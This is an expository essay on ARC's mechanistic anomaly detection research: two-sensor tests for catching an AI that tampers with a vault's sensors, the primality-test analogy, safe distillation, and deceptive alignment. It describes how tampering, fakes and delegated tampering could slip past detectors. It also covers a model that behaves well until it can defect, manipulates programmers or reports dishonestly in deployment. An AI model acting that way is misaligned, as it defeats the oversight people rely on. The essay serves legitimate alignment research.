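Faults produce about one in 1,000 of the camera's positive readings, but only one in a million of the cases where both sensors are on. A sub-explanation can therefore leave out coinciding faults and still account for almost all of the joint signal in the trusted set, yet account for none of it when someone manipulates both sensors.

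The second sensor also lets the builder choose a much smaller ε. With only the camera, ε would have to be above one in 1,000 for the test to leave the fault out. With both sensors, it only has to be above one in a million, so the test will flag fewer rare but harmless mechanisms.

This improvement depends on how often the sensors fail together. Suppose a power cut freezes both on their last good reading in one case in 10,000. In the million cases, this produces about 50 false joint readings when the diamond is absent. That is one in 10,000 of the joint signal, and 100 times as many as the independent faults produce. With an ε of two in a million, every plausibly good sub-explanation would have to include the power cut, so a thief who cut the power could get past the test. The builder has to set ε according to how often the most common shared fault occurs, which may be hard to estimate.

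The trusted set also needs cases in which the diamond is known to be missing. If the diamond were always there, both sensors would always be on, so they would agree every time even if they were independent. In the equation, each ½ inside a bracket would become 1, so the last term would be (1 − 1)(1 − 1) = 0, and there would be no correlation to explain. If no one robs the vault, its owner could create these cases by occasionally removing the diamond. If the diamond stands for people, examples of an empty room might serve the same purpose.

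### Explaining each sensor separately

The second sensor helps the test recognise tampering, but it does not yet save the wall. No thief appeared in the trusted set, so a sub-explanation can still leave out "the wall stopped him", and the test still flags the plan. Christiano therefore adds a condition. Whatever a sub-explanation leaves out, it must explain why the camera is on for the new input, and it must also explain why the scale is on. The score becomes

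score(x\*) = the lowest share of "both sensors are on" at x\* that any permitted sub-explanation explains,

where a permitted sub-explanation must

1. explain at least 1 − ε of "both sensors are on" across the trusted set,
2. explain "the camera is on" at x\*, and
3. explain "the scale is on" at x\*.

The table shows which links between events the test can leave out for each plan.

| Link | Wall plan | Tampering plan |
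|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe → both sensors are on together | Must stay, because the trusted set needs it | Must stay, because the trusted set needs it |
| The wall stops the thief → the diamond is safe | Must stay, because neither reading has an explanation without it | Not at work |
| Tampering → the camera is on | Not at work | Must stay, to explain the camera |
| Tampering → the scale is on | Not at work | Must stay, to explain the scale |
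| Tampering → both sensors are on together | Not at work | Can be left out |
| Share of the joint signal still explained | All | None |

If the AI builds the wall, any explanation of the camera's reading has to include the link from the wall to the safe diamond, because the diamond would not be there without the wall. Explaining the trusted set requires the link from a safe diamond to both sensors being on together. An explanation with both links also explains why both sensors are on under the AI's plan, so the plan passes. The nanobot defence could pass in the same way.

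If the AI tampers with the sensors, a sub-explanation has to include the tampering with both the camera and the scale. But it can leave out their joint effect, which hardly ever occurred in the trusted set, so the plan fails. Saying that each sensor is on but not both is odd, but Xu accepts contradictory descriptions of this kind, as with the coinciding faults.

This works even if a single act affects both sensors, as long as the explanation has separate terms for the effect on each sensor and for their joint effect. If the only term is "tampering turns both sensors on", the test has to keep it to explain the individual readings. That term also explains the joint signal, so the test doesn't flag the tampering.

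### Five levers

Xu illustrates the construction with a predictor whose input is the positions of five levers, all initially off. A thief is coming, and nothing like this happened in training. Turning on the first three levers builds a wall that stops him. The fourth lever turns on the first sensor, and the fifth turns on the second. Each lever costs $1 to flip.

A search for the cheapest plan that turns on both sensors will choose levers 4 and 5, at a cost of $2, and the thief will take the diamond. The basic test would reject this plan, but it would reject the wall as well. With the added condition, the results differ:

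| Levers turned on | Cost | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | $2 | The thief takes the diamond, but both sensors are on | Flagged |
| 1, 2 and 3 | $3 | The wall stops the thief, and both sensors are on | Passes |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | $4 | The wall stops the thief, and lever 4 also turns on the first sensor | Passes |
| All five | $5 | The wall stops the thief, and levers 4 and 5 also turn on both sensors | Flagged, although the diamond is safe |

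The $4 plan passes because only the diamond can explain the second sensor's reading, so the wall has to stay in the explanation. Xu remarks that it does not really matter whether the AI flips levers 4 and 5 as well as building the wall. Flipping them makes no difference to the diamond, but it does affect the test described here. When all five levers are on, a sub-explanation can attribute each sensor's reading to its own lever and leave out the wall, so nothing in it explains the joint signal. The test then raises a false alarm, which does no harm here because a cheaper plan passes.

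Xu's example again assumes a benign predictor. It also makes the explanation easy to divide, since each lever has a known effect.

### The fake diamond

Allowing the diamond to be there for any reason makes some tampering harder to catch. The thief could replace the diamond with a fake that looks and weighs the same. If the predictor has one internal quantity for "an object that looks and weighs like the diamond is on the scale", the camera image and the scale reading both trace back to that quantity. The fake then counts as a new reason for that object to be present, and the plan may pass. Comparing the whole history of the forecast would have flagged the swap, because the image no longer stayed the same for its usual reason.

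More sensors could help if some of them respond to a difference between the diamond and the fake. Christiano presents two sensors as the simplest case and writes that the real world offers a much richer set of relationships. But each added sensor rules out only the fakes it can distinguish from the diamond. Detecting a swap for a perfect replica would require some way to register that the diamond had left.

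In 2022, ARC had mostly put this construction aside until it knew more about how its explanations would work. Christiano thought the construction looked plausible for the simple explanations ARC was then studying, which track averages, variances and covariances through a network.

### What half-finished tampering looks like

Matolcsi describes a later ARC proposal and thinks the two-sensor construction was a forerunner of it. The proposal relies on sensors' tendency to contradict each other if somebody tampers with only some of them. If an AI plans to doctor two cameras and gets to only one, that camera shows a diamond and the other shows an empty pedestal. Half-finished honest work may fail, but it does not produce this contradiction. If the AI skips locking the door, the thief takes the diamond and both cameras show that it is gone.

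To use this, the builder gives the predictor a plan with some of its actions left out and checks whether the forecast readings agree. If any selection of the actions leads to contradictory readings, the plan involves tampering. With Xu's levers, leaving lever 5 out of the tampering plan turns on the first sensor but not the second, so the builder rejects the plan. Leaving out part of the wall plan might let the thief in, but then both sensors would be off. The readings agree whether or not the thief gets in, so the builder accepts the wall plan.

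This check does not compare the plan with anything in a trusted set, so a new defence is not at a disadvantage. People only have to recognise when two readings contradict each other. But the predictor has to give sensible forecasts for incomplete plans, and it may not have been trained to do that.

Matolcsi considers it a clever idea that might be useful in some cases, but he has several doubts. One is the amount of computation, since a plan with n actions has 2ⁿ possible selections, which is 32 for five levers but more than 10¹⁵ for 50 actions. He is not very worried about this, because an efficient search can probably avoid trying them all. In simple cases it could leave out one action at a time, which takes only 50 forecasts for a plan with 50 actions. But if the plan includes a backup method for doctoring each camera, leaving out one action will not reveal anything. The search would then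 have to try leaving out each of the 1,225 pairs, and further backups would require larger groups.

### Hired helpers and a thief who tampers

The check can also miss tampering that the AI delegates. Suppose the AI plans to hire people to doctor the cameras, or to build another AI that will do it. If the builder leaves out the hiring, nobody touches the cameras and they all show the theft. If the builder keeps the hiring in, the workers doctor every camera. Neither forecast is contradictory, so the plan passes.

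As Matolcsi understands it, ARC's answer is to leave out parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. The explanation of the forecast might have one step for what the workers do to the first camera and another for the second. Removing one of these steps would produce the contradiction, even though a single payment led to both. This resembles the two-sensor construction, which separates the effects of tampering on each sensor from their joint effect.

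However, the explanation may not contain these details. Matolcsi gives the example of food on a shop's shelves. He expects the food to be there because the shop has fairly competent employees whose job is to stock the shelves, although he does not know where they buy it or how they transport it. He calls this a teleological explanation, one that relies on somebody having a goal and being good at achieving it. Explanations of a world full of agents probably need some steps like this. But if the explanation says only that the hired people want the cameras to show a diamond and are competent, it fits guards and saboteurs equally well. It also has no separate step for each camera that the builder could remove.

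In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi expects ARC to answer that an explanation needs to cover only what the AI knows. He never understood how to turn this into a procedure. If the AI hired the workers because they would doctor the cameras, an explanation of its forecast should include that reason, but ARC's expected answer gives the builder no method for making sure that it does.

Christiano replied in the comments in 2026, after returning to ARC. He agreed that if an AI builds another AI to do a job, people will be uncertain whether the new one is aligned, and added that the first AI will be uncertain too. ARC does not promise that an aligned AI will succeed in aligning the systems it builds. It hopes to help AI researchers in the same way as human ones, by developing good techniques they can use. This is a reasonable limit when the first AI does not know what its successor will do,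 because it then has no latent knowledge of this to elicit. The reply does not settle the case where the first AI does know and has delegated the tampering for that reason.

Leaving out parts of an explanation can also go wrong when the AI is honest. Matolcsi points out that an honest defence succeeds only because of facts such as gravity being constant, and he does not know whether removing that fact would make the forecast contradictory. The two-sensor construction partly addresses this by requiring a sub-explanation to cover the trusted set, so the builder cannot leave out gravity if it matters throughout that set. A check that allows any part to be left out would need another rule for deciding which parts matter.

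A different problem arises when a thief tries to steal the diamond and doctor every camera to hide the theft, and the AI protects both the diamond and the cameras. If the builder leaves out half of the AI's actions, the thief may reach half of the cameras. Their readings then contradict those of the other cameras, and the check flags an honest plan. Matolcsi reports that ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no proposed solution. He considers it somewhat serious, but less worrying than some other problems.

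The example doesn't need a thief. If an AI's plan includes wiping dust from one camera, leaving out that step could produce a blank picture while the scale still registers a diamond. Any plan that keeps the sensors working might fail the check in the same way. The two-sensor construction may handle these cases better. It would have to keep the protection or the cleaning to explain each sensor's reading, and the diamond would still explain why both sensors are on.

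### The link to explanations

Matolcsi's broadest objection is that the idea has little to do with the rest of ARC's research. Good explanations might offer a more principled way to leave out parts of a plan or of the reasons why it works. But as far as he knows, nobody had worked out how to do this, and ARC's work on mechanistic anomaly detection still looked for outputs produced for unusual reasons. To him, the check for half-finished tampering felt like something ARC added after realising that its original proposal did not work in new situations. He says he may have misunderstood the version based on explanations, and he invites corrections from anyone who knows the history better.

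Cruder experiments may not need that theory. If people could read the plan, they could delete half of its sentences and see how the forecast changed. Matolcsi expects that somewhat unprincipled deletions could be made to work even if the plan is in a language only the AI understands. He also supports adding random noise to a model's activations, which some researchers call "getting the AI drunk", to see whether signs of tampering or deception emerge. Finding a contradiction this way would be useful evidence of tampering, but finding none would be weak evidence that the plan involved no tampering.

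In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano writes that he still believes mechanistic explanations will help people define goals in terms of the causes of what they observe. ARC has not spent much time on this recently. It has concentrated on the earlier step of finding explanations at all, because he thinks that will probably be the main bottleneck. A separate overview of ARC's research lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of its plan.

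In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says people could use an explanation of the model to estimate the chance that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident. This question does not depend on whether a plan is new. He has AI takeover attempts in mind, but the question also applies to the vault. A wall would still be there when investigators opened the door, whereas a doctored camera might not fool them once they saw the empty pedestal.

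This does not work if the investigation would miss the tampering. Christiano suggests asking what people would find if they shut down every AI and held a large investigation at the most damning moment. He thinks reliable answers to such questions would provide most of what ARC wants, and that getting them would require solving the core difficulties of alignment. He still calls the approach "far from bulletproof", because people would eventually have to work out how to refer to the causes of their observations and not just to the observations.

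## Explanations and distinctions that may be out of reach

Christiano's test and the two-sensor condition both start with an explanation of the predictor's behaviour that is already divided into mechanisms. They assume that somebody can find such an explanation, and that a program can identify which mechanism produced a new forecast in a reasonable time. Either assumption could be false, and ARC has no proof of either.

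### Why ARC looks for worst cases

In ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, Christiano describes what he would count as a decisive solution to alignment. Researchers would state robust assumptions about machine learning and prove that their method has certain good properties under those assumptions. They would then argue convincingly that these properties remove the existing reasons to fear that AI may deliberately disempower people. A single coherent counterexample would break such a proof, so ARC looks for counterexamples, including very contrived ones.

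Ordinary testing may not reveal the problem. Christiano warns in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* that if developers keep improving their sensors, they may end up with AI systems that work well for a long time and then fail abruptly and catastrophically.

A counterexample shows that a method can fail, but not how often it will. Christiano accepts that a pathological case may interest only theorists, and that it doesn't show how to measure failures or design methods that degrade gracefully. He attributes only a minority of ARC's expected impact to decisive solutions, but aims for them partly because he thinks doing so leads to better and faster research.

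### The "human neuron"

Christiano divided ARC's plan into three tasks: defining explanations formally, finding them, and checking whether a particular output arises from a given one. He had some intuition for why the defining and checking tasks should be possible, but no simple story for finding explanations, which he called the natural candidate for the main technical risk.

Christiano's argument for optimism starts from an oversimplified example. Suppose researchers find a neuron that represents the predictor's belief about whether a person is in front of the camera. They confirm by experiment that faces appear in the forecast when the neuron is on, and that it tends to turn on when one would expect a person to be there. Christiano thinks that finding this neuron is the hard part of explaining why the model so often forecasts faces. If the neuron really captures the model's belief, it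 will stay off when the face on camera is a doctored picture, so the explanation is specific enough for a detector to use.

He does not expect a real network to contain such a neuron. The belief might be a weighted combination of many neurons, or a more complicated function of the activations. Reading the belief requires finding that function, and so does explaining the forecasts. Finding an explanation should therefore be about as hard as finding the feature, which interpretability researchers are trying to do anyway. It might even be easier, because those researchers often want explanations that are small or understandable to people, and a detector doesn't need its explanations to be either.

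The experiments in this story would not be enough to pick out the right neuron. A neuron for "the camera will show a face" would behave the same way on ordinary inputs but would also turn on when somebody doctored the picture. Christiano raises a different doubt, that an intuitively satisfying explanation may not be a valid heuristic argument in the sense ARC needs.

### Searching while the model trains

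With a formal definition of an explanation and a program that checks proposed ones, finding an explanation becomes a search problem. The simplest hope is that explanations are no larger than the models they explain. Christiano's example is the correlation between the words "happy" and "smile" in the output of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters. The explanation might have as many as 175 billion parameters, far too many for anyone to read, but a program could search for it while the model is being trained.

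If both searches were exhaustive, finding the explanation would take no longer than finding the model. If training instead improves the model in small random steps, the argument requires that the explanation can be updated after each step with a change no larger than the change to the model. Christiano thinks an argument that works for this kind of search can very plausibly be extended to gradient descent.

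But he doesn't think explanations are always smaller than models. The rules of the Game of Life fit into perhaps 200 bits, but a correlation between two distant cells might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC's post on gliders suggests how a search for explanations could still succeed.

In the post, scientists who don't know the rules of the game watch two cells, A and B, which lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each is alive in 0.1% of time steps. If the two were independent, A would be alive and B alive exactly 100 steps later in

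0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001%

of steps. In fact this happens in 0.01% of steps, which is 100 times as often. The scientists train a model that reproduces the readings. Suppose it does so by filling a large grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, and then simulating the game for 1,000 steps.

The simplest heuristic argument treats all cells as independent and predicts no correlation between A and B. A better one adds a sequence of events: the five live cells of a glider appear in the right place, and nothing blocks the glider's path. This raises the estimate to about 0.004%, which is 40 times the estimate for independent cells but still less than half the true rate. It also provides a simple detector, a program that checks whether those five cells appeared on a new input and whether the path was clear. If either check fails, the two readings matched for some other reason. The scientists can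 use this detector without learning what a glider is.

A program can find the five live cells of a glider because they turn up by chance. A glider fits into a three-by-three block, with five cells alive and four dead. At a density of 10%, a given block contains one particular glider shape with probability 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁴, or about 6.6 in a million, so a grid of a million cells starts with six or seven copies of that shape. A search that uses as much computation as the simulation will therefore find gliders about as fast as they emerge. A given pattern of 250 cells would practically never appear by chance, so it would not cause a noticeable correlation unless something simpler kept producing it.

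This is why Christiano finds it plausible that finding an explanation is no harder than finding and running the model. But gliders are an easy case, because they form by chance. Training adjusts a network's weights over very many steps, and a search that only runs the finished network may not find a mechanism that took that long to build.

ARC's *Competing with sampling*, a post from 2025, states a version of the conjecture that takes training into account. For every training algorithm, there should be an explaining algorithm that receives the same random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the training data. It builds the explanation as the training algorithm builds the network, and

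time to explain ≤ constant × time to train.

Given this explanation, an estimator should predict the network's average output at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs would, with about the same amount of computation. If explaining the network takes as much computation as training it, the total doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice to avoid catastrophe.

This version does not require the estimator to verify the explanation. ARC imagines a training algorithm that tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusual by chance. The explaining algorithm has access to this process and can report the result, but it cannot give a short proof, so the estimator has to accept the claim without verifying it. This is reasonable if people control both algorithms, but it removes part of the earlier argument, in which a checking program made the search well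 defined.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says he thinks it very likely that every computational regularity has a good explanation, because people have eventually explained essentially every surprising one in mathematics and physics. He gives a probability below 50% to the claim that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it.

### If the search fails

Christiano thinks the rest of the plan would still be useful. Researchers might get methods that find explanations in practice, though not in the worst case. They would have a precise goal for interpretability and a way to measure their progress towards it. They might also learn which behaviours are hard to explain, and why. He expects an obstacle to ARC's search would probably be an obstacle to interpretability in general.

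A sceptic could object that ARC has only moved the whole difficulty of alignment into the task of finding an explanation. Christiano answers that in alignment it has traditionally been conceptually hard even to define what people want, so reducing the problem to a well-posed search would be progress even if the search proved intractable. This is a fair answer, but it depends on a formal definition, which ARC still lacks for anomaly detection.

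A worse possibility is that no efficient program can distinguish honest protection of the diamond from tampering. In that case, training could not produce a reporter that makes the distinction, even with perfect labels for whether the diamond was really there in every case, however complicated. Christiano says it would then be wrong to talk about "eliciting" knowledge, because there is a deep sense in which the model does not know that it is tampering.

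### Two kinds of number that pass the same test

His best example of how this might happen comes from number theory. The Fermat test is a quick way to check whether a whole number n is prime:

1. Pick a random whole number a smaller than n.
2. Divide aⁿ by n and note the remainder. Repeated squaring makes this fast even when n is very large.
3. If the remainder is a, the number passes.

Every prime passes the test. For example, when n = 7 and a = 2, doubling each of the numbers from 1 to 6 and dividing by 7 leaves the remainders 2, 4, 6, 1, 3 and 5, which are the same six numbers in a different order. So 2⁶ × (1 × 2 × … × 6) leaves the same remainder as 1 × 2 × … × 6. Since 7 does not divide that product, 2⁶ must leave remainder 1, and 2⁷ must leave remainder 2. The same reasoning works for any prime. Most composite numbers fail the test for most choices of a. For example, 2¹⁵ leaves remainder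 8, rather than 2, when divided by 15.

The number 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 is composite, but it passes for every a. To see why, consider one prime factor p at a time. If p does not divide a, then a raised to the power p − 1 leaves 1 on division by p, as in the example with 7. So does a⁵⁶⁰, provided that p − 1 divides 560:

| Prime factor p | p − 1 | 560 as a multiple of p − 1 | Remainder of a⁵⁶⁰ on division by p |
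|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 × 280 | 1 |
| 11 | 10 | 10 × 56 | 1 |
| 17 | 16 | 16 × 35 | 1 |

Multiplying by a once more shows that a⁵⁶¹ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If p does divide a, both leave 0. So 3, 11 and 17 all divide a⁵⁶¹ − a, and therefore 561 divides it too. Composite numbers that pass for every a are called Carmichael numbers.

Christiano writes that a number n passes exactly when p − 1 divides n − 1 for every prime factor p of n. The condition also has to exclude repeated prime factors, because 9 satisfies it as stated, but 2⁹ leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 9, not 2. Primes and Carmichael numbers pass for different reasons. A prime's only prime factor is itself, so p − 1 equals n − 1. The prime factors of 561 are 3, 11 and 17, and it is a coincidence that 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560.

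Below one million there are 78,498 primes and only 43 Carmichael numbers, so someone who tests random numbers will hardly ever be misled. The danger comes from searching for a number that passes and also has a property that is rare among primes and common among composites. An extreme example is searching for a multiple of 17, above 17 itself, that passes. No prime qualifies, and the first number that does is 561.

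In the vault, the diamond appearing on camera corresponds to passing the test, a diamond that is really there to a prime, and successful tampering to a Carmichael number. As thieves become more capable, actually protecting the diamond gets harder, and a search for plans with good forecasts will find more and more tampering. The predictor would forecast the camera image correctly each time, using a computation that doesn't distinguish tampering from a diamond that is really there.

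One reader thought this was a capability problem rather than an alignment problem. The reader argued that an AI cannot learn about a kind of tampering that never appears in its training data, and that developers can train on new cases once they catch them. Christiano replied that he was worried about tampering whose success follows from the same rules the AI uses for its ordinary predictions, not about effects the AI cannot predict, because it would not choose plans that rely on those. Similarly, someone who can run the Fermat test can find Carmichael numbers by trying numbers one by one, without knowing what makes them different.

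### How a better test exposes 561

The Miller–Rabin test separates the two kinds of number by checking steps that the Fermat test skips. It relies on the fact that if n is prime and x² leaves remainder 1 when divided by n, then x leaves remainder 1 or n − 1. This is because n divides x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1), and a prime that divides a product divides one of its factors.

The test starts with aⁿ⁻¹ and keeps halving the exponent for as long as the remainder is 1. If n is prime, the first remainder other than 1 has to be n − 1. For n = 561 and a = 2, the results are:

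| Power of 2 | Remainder on division by 561 |
|---|---|
| 2⁵⁶⁰ | 1 |
| 2²⁸⁰ | 1 |
| 2¹⁴⁰ | 67 |

If 561 were prime, the last row would contain 1 or 560, so 561 is composite. We can check this directly, because 67² − 1 = 66 × 68 = 8 × 561, yet 561 divides neither 66 nor 68. The number 67 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 or 11, but 16 when divided by 17, so the result is no longer the same for every prime factor. Of the 560 possible values of a, only 10 fail to show that 561 is composite.

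### What the example proves

Primality is not a counterexample to the claim that an efficient procedure can always separate clearly distinct mechanisms, because the Miller–Rabin test exists. Christiano knew of no counterexamples, but he did not take much comfort from this because the claim covers every possible circuit and would have consequences for number theory and many other fields. Counterexamples are also hard to look for when nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms", and people may be tempted to redraw the definition to exclude an awkward case. Christiano guessed there was perhaps a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

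The example shows that a computation's output can depend on structure that the computation never makes explicit. The Fermat test's result depends on the factors of n, but the test doesn't find any of them. Christiano gives a second case, in which calculating a determinant (a single number computed from a table of numbers) reveals whether two groups can be paired up completely, without producing the pairs. So we can't assume that a model represents a fact in a readable form just because the fact affects its output.

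It also shows that someone can have a mechanism without being able to distinguish it from another. Mathematicians knew the Fermat test for many years before they had a robust test, which Christiano dates to the 1970s. Miller–Rabin looks similar to the Fermat test, but there is no obvious way to turn one into the other automatically. Miller–Rabin is also somewhat more complicated, so training might find the Fermat test and never find Miller–Rabin.

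Christiano would like a way to describe the better test as a small addition to the weaker one, such as an instruction to randomise parts of it. If specifying those parts took fewer parameters than the Fermat test itself, training might produce the improvement about as quickly as it produced the original. He thinks this is most plausible for a third test, a randomised version of the AKS test, which adds an unknown X to a. If n is prime, the coefficients of (a + X)ⁿ and aⁿ + Xⁿ differ only by multiples of n. This fails for n = 561 and a = 1, because the coefficient of X³ in (1 + X)⁵⁶¹ leaves a remainder of 187 when divided by 561. An automatic way to get from the Fermat test to either of the stronger tests would make Christiano meaningfully more optimistic about the general claim.

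### A procedure can exist without anyone being able to find it

In the comments, Benton pointed out that "being able to distinguish mechanisms" can mean two things:

- There is an efficient program that takes an input and determines which mechanism the model uses on it.
- There is an efficient program that takes the model itself and produces a program of that kind.

Someone building a detector needs the ability in the second item, because knowing that a good program exists doesn't help them write it. Miller–Rabin is the kind of program the first item describes for the Fermat test, but nobody has a general method that would have produced it from that test. Benton doubted that even the weaker claim holds for every model. He was more hopeful about tampering, partly because people would have no chance of aligning an AI if no program could distinguish tampering from honest success.

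Christiano largely agreed, but thought the stronger claim was implausible if taken literally, because someone could scramble a circuit so thoroughly that no efficient program could recover its structure from the result. He proposed giving the program a hint, provided the hint is no harder to learn than the model was. A training process that could find the scrambled circuit should then also be able to find the hint needed to unscramble it.

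ARC took up the same problem in 2026. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so that an efficient observer learns nothing from the code beyond what the program outputs for each input. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, analysing them after training would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record each new structure as it enters the weights. This would not help someone who receives a finished network from a developer they don't trust and has no record of its training. ARC has also studied a formal notion of backdoors in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, where "obfuscation" refers to this kind of scrambling.

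### What else would fail

If no efficient procedure can separate tampering from honest protection, Christiano argues, the trouble extends well beyond anomaly detection:

- Rewarding a reporter for honesty would not work. An honest reporter might have a very low loss, but gradient descent could not find one.
- Interpretability would run into the same problem. Whatever it means to understand the model, nobody could use that understanding to tell which kind of plan they were looking at.
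- In debate, AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, and in amplification, people reach judgements with the help of AI assistants. Neither would help if the best plans come from an opaque predictor. These methods might merely produce less capable systems instead of tampering, but developers would then be under pressure to abandon them.
- Recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems, could still work if people and their assistants can protect the sensors from attackers with better predictors. Christiano finds this very plausible, but it needs further evidence about the real world.

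So any method that keeps working as AI improves would need to use some fact about tampering beyond its being a different mechanism. Christiano allows that developers may manage without one for a long time, possibly even with fairly superhuman systems.

### Ways round the problem

His outline promises four candidate ways to deal with tampering if mechanisms cannot be separated, but the post goes on to describe three.

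One option is to make tampering harder than the task itself. Developers would install many redundant sensors and study how an attacker might defeat them, with help from AI systems. They would only need to judge whether a particular record of actions and observations might involve tampering, which is easier than building a sensor that always detects a rebellion, and they could reject anything even slightly suspicious. One reader suggested putting a tag with a cryptographic secret inside the diamond, so that it could keep proving its identity through the camera. A thief would have to steal the secret, or reroute the tag's signal, between two frames.

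Christiano has two worries about this. The first is that if a "sensor reading" means whatever ends up in a dataset, an AI that rebels successfully can rewrite the dataset afterwards, and no amount of hardware will prevent it. He also worries, as he and his colleagues did in 2021, that relying on sensors to hold off one's own AI is dangerously unstable.

Another candidate is to make the sensors just robust enough that nobody can defeat them by accident. Random actions would then almost never tamper with them, so a system that often proposed tampering would have to be aiming at it in some sense. Developers would need to show that the part of the system that proposes plans can distinguish deliberate tampering from honest work, even if the predictor can't. Christiano considers this the main obstacle, since a planner might also find successful plans without distinguishing the two. But he could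 not easily turn the primality example into an example of such a planner, which suggests that planning may be a different problem from prediction.

The last candidate relies on the AI understanding its situation. Developers would define knowledge formally, design a detector that catches tampering the AI knows about, and verify that the AI understands enough for the detector to apply. Christiano suspects that cases like primality arise only because being prime is more like a raw fact, with little internal structure. A model that predicts human faces through a detailed understanding of people and cameras may be unable to confuse a person with a picture. Developers could also monitor how hard it is for the AI to answer questions honestly, and treat growing difficulty as a warning. He calls this a vague catch-all, and it brings back the undefined notion of knowledge that anomaly detection was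 meant to avoid.

### Copying a slow model that people trust

Researchers can more easily study whether a detector can separate mechanisms when everyone agrees on what counts as an anomaly. Matolcsi describes a setting called safe distillation, which ARC often used for this purpose. Developers trust a slow model that reasons at length before it answers. They train a faster model to give the same answers, but they worry that it may do so only during training. The detector must flag any case where the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would have given. It must also run about as fast as the fast model, so it cannot run the slow model and compare answers.

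Developers could run the slow model on a random sample of cases, but if they check only 1%, they have a 1% chance of catching a single disastrous answer in time. Matolcsi says ARC thought it would definitely have to solve safe distillation on the way to mechanistic anomaly detection. This may be possible because the fast model has learned to solve the same problems, so examining the right parts of it might reveal the slow model's answer even when its output does not.

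Matolcsi never saw how the slow model would help anyone find those parts. The vague plan was to look for circuits in the two models that play equivalent roles. In his counterexample, the fast model is a very strong chess program, and the slow one is an exhaustive search that follows every possible line of play to the end. With 30 choices at each move, searching even ten moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means examining about 590 trillion lines. The two models will often choose the same move, but Matolcsi cannot imagine matching the chess program's activations to parts of the search. Without such a match, it is hard to explain why they usually agree, or to notice when the program plays a bad move on purpose.

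This argument counts against matching the two models, but it does not rule out a detector that works from the fast model alone. The chess program might have an internal estimate of the best move, and a detector could compare that estimate with the move the program makes. But finding the estimate is the original problem, and the slow model has not made it easier.

Matolcsi is similarly pessimistic about less extreme cases. A fast model may answer in a single pass, while a slow one writes out a long chain of reasoning, and he sees no way to find corresponding thoughts in the two. If the models can also search the web or consult people, an explanation of why they agree has to include what is on the web, which can't be learned by analyzing the weights.

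### Estimating outputs without sampling

ARC's recent work has focused on predicting a network's average output from its weights, without running it on sample inputs, and has so far produced very little that someone building a detector could use directly. The strongest published result comes from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which applies heuristic arguments of the kind described earlier to simple layered networks with random weights. In networks 256 neurons wide, the best methods outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four, but some versions did worse than sampling with eight. The methods were especially good at estimating the probability of rare outputs, which could help developers train models to avoid rare disasters. But they have good guarantees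 only for untrained networks, and the mechanisms a detector must separate come from training. In 2025, ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with two layers of weights, only the second of them trained. When it announced a 2026 contest for better methods, it acknowledged that even tiny trained networks remain difficult. An accurate average also does not identify the mechanism behind any single output. According to ARC, nobody has yet turned the hope behind mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

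## Catching a model that behaves well until it can defect

Most of the cases so far involve a predictor with no goals of its own. The danger in deceptive alignment is instead that the model has goals its developers did not intend, and behaves well only while good behaviour serves those goals.

*Deceptive Alignment*, an essay on models that learn goals of their own, describes why a model might behave well until it can defect. Its programmers could modify it, shut it down or choose not to deploy it, which would reduce its influence on the future. The model therefore has a reason to do what they want until the threat has passed. In extreme cases it might try to remove the threat by exploiting flaws in the software it runs on or by manipulating the programmers. People often call the eventual betrayal a "treacherous turn", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

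Testing such a model may reveal little, because it has the same reason to behave well in the tests. The model may not need to fool any sensors either. Matolcsi points out that if losing the diamond is itself the catastrophe, and the model knows that people no longer watch it constantly, it can just take the diamond. In that case, the detector has to raise the alarm before the model's output takes effect.

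Xu hopes that the same method can catch both tampering and betrayal, because in both cases the AI stops choosing its actions by the mechanism it used in training. But the builder may have to watch more of the system than in the vault example, where Xu left out the policy and assumed a benign predictor. A decision to defect could arise in the policy, or in a predictor that only pretends to predict. If the builder watches the policy too, new kinds of planning will again cause false alarms.

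### A predictor that wants paperclips

In the Alignment Research Center post, Christiano imagines developers who train a network to predict videos. The resulting network chooses whichever output it expects to lead to the most paperclips. During training, it predicts accurately because it calculates that it must do so to survive. In deployment, it calculates that false forecasts would help a robot rebellion and so lead to more paperclips.

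Both behaviours use the same parts of the network, so a detector that only checked which parts were active would miss the change. Christiano hopes to distinguish the behaviours by what makes the outputs vary. In training, the forecasts vary because the model's beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. Once the model defects, the forecasts vary with what it finds useful for people to believe, and perhaps also with its decision about honesty.

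A simplified version shows how this fits his formulation of the task. Let b be the model's real forecast of how safe the diamond will look, and s the answer that best serves its ends. Let t be 1 if the model answers honestly and 0 if it does not. The output is b + (1 − t)(s − b), so its deviation from the mean on a new input is

f(x\*) − E[f] = (b − E[f]) + (1 − t)(s − b).

On the trusted set, t is always 1 and the last term is zero. Suppose the mean is 6, and on a new input the model predicts a score of 2 but reports 9. The deviation is 3, of which −4 comes from the model's prediction and +7 from its dishonest report. A score of 9 may be ordinary, but a detector that could separate the two terms would flag the 7. The separation is easy in this version because the network has a switch for honesty.

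A model could also defect without any wish to deceive. Christiano describes an honest predictor that suspects it is in a simulation created to influence predictors like itself. It forecasts normally in ordinary conditions, but at key moments it concludes that the simulators are likely to introduce errors to change its behaviour, and it gives unreasonable forecasts. He thinks this should count as a mechanistic anomaly for the same reasons as the paperclip case.

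### The check that always passes

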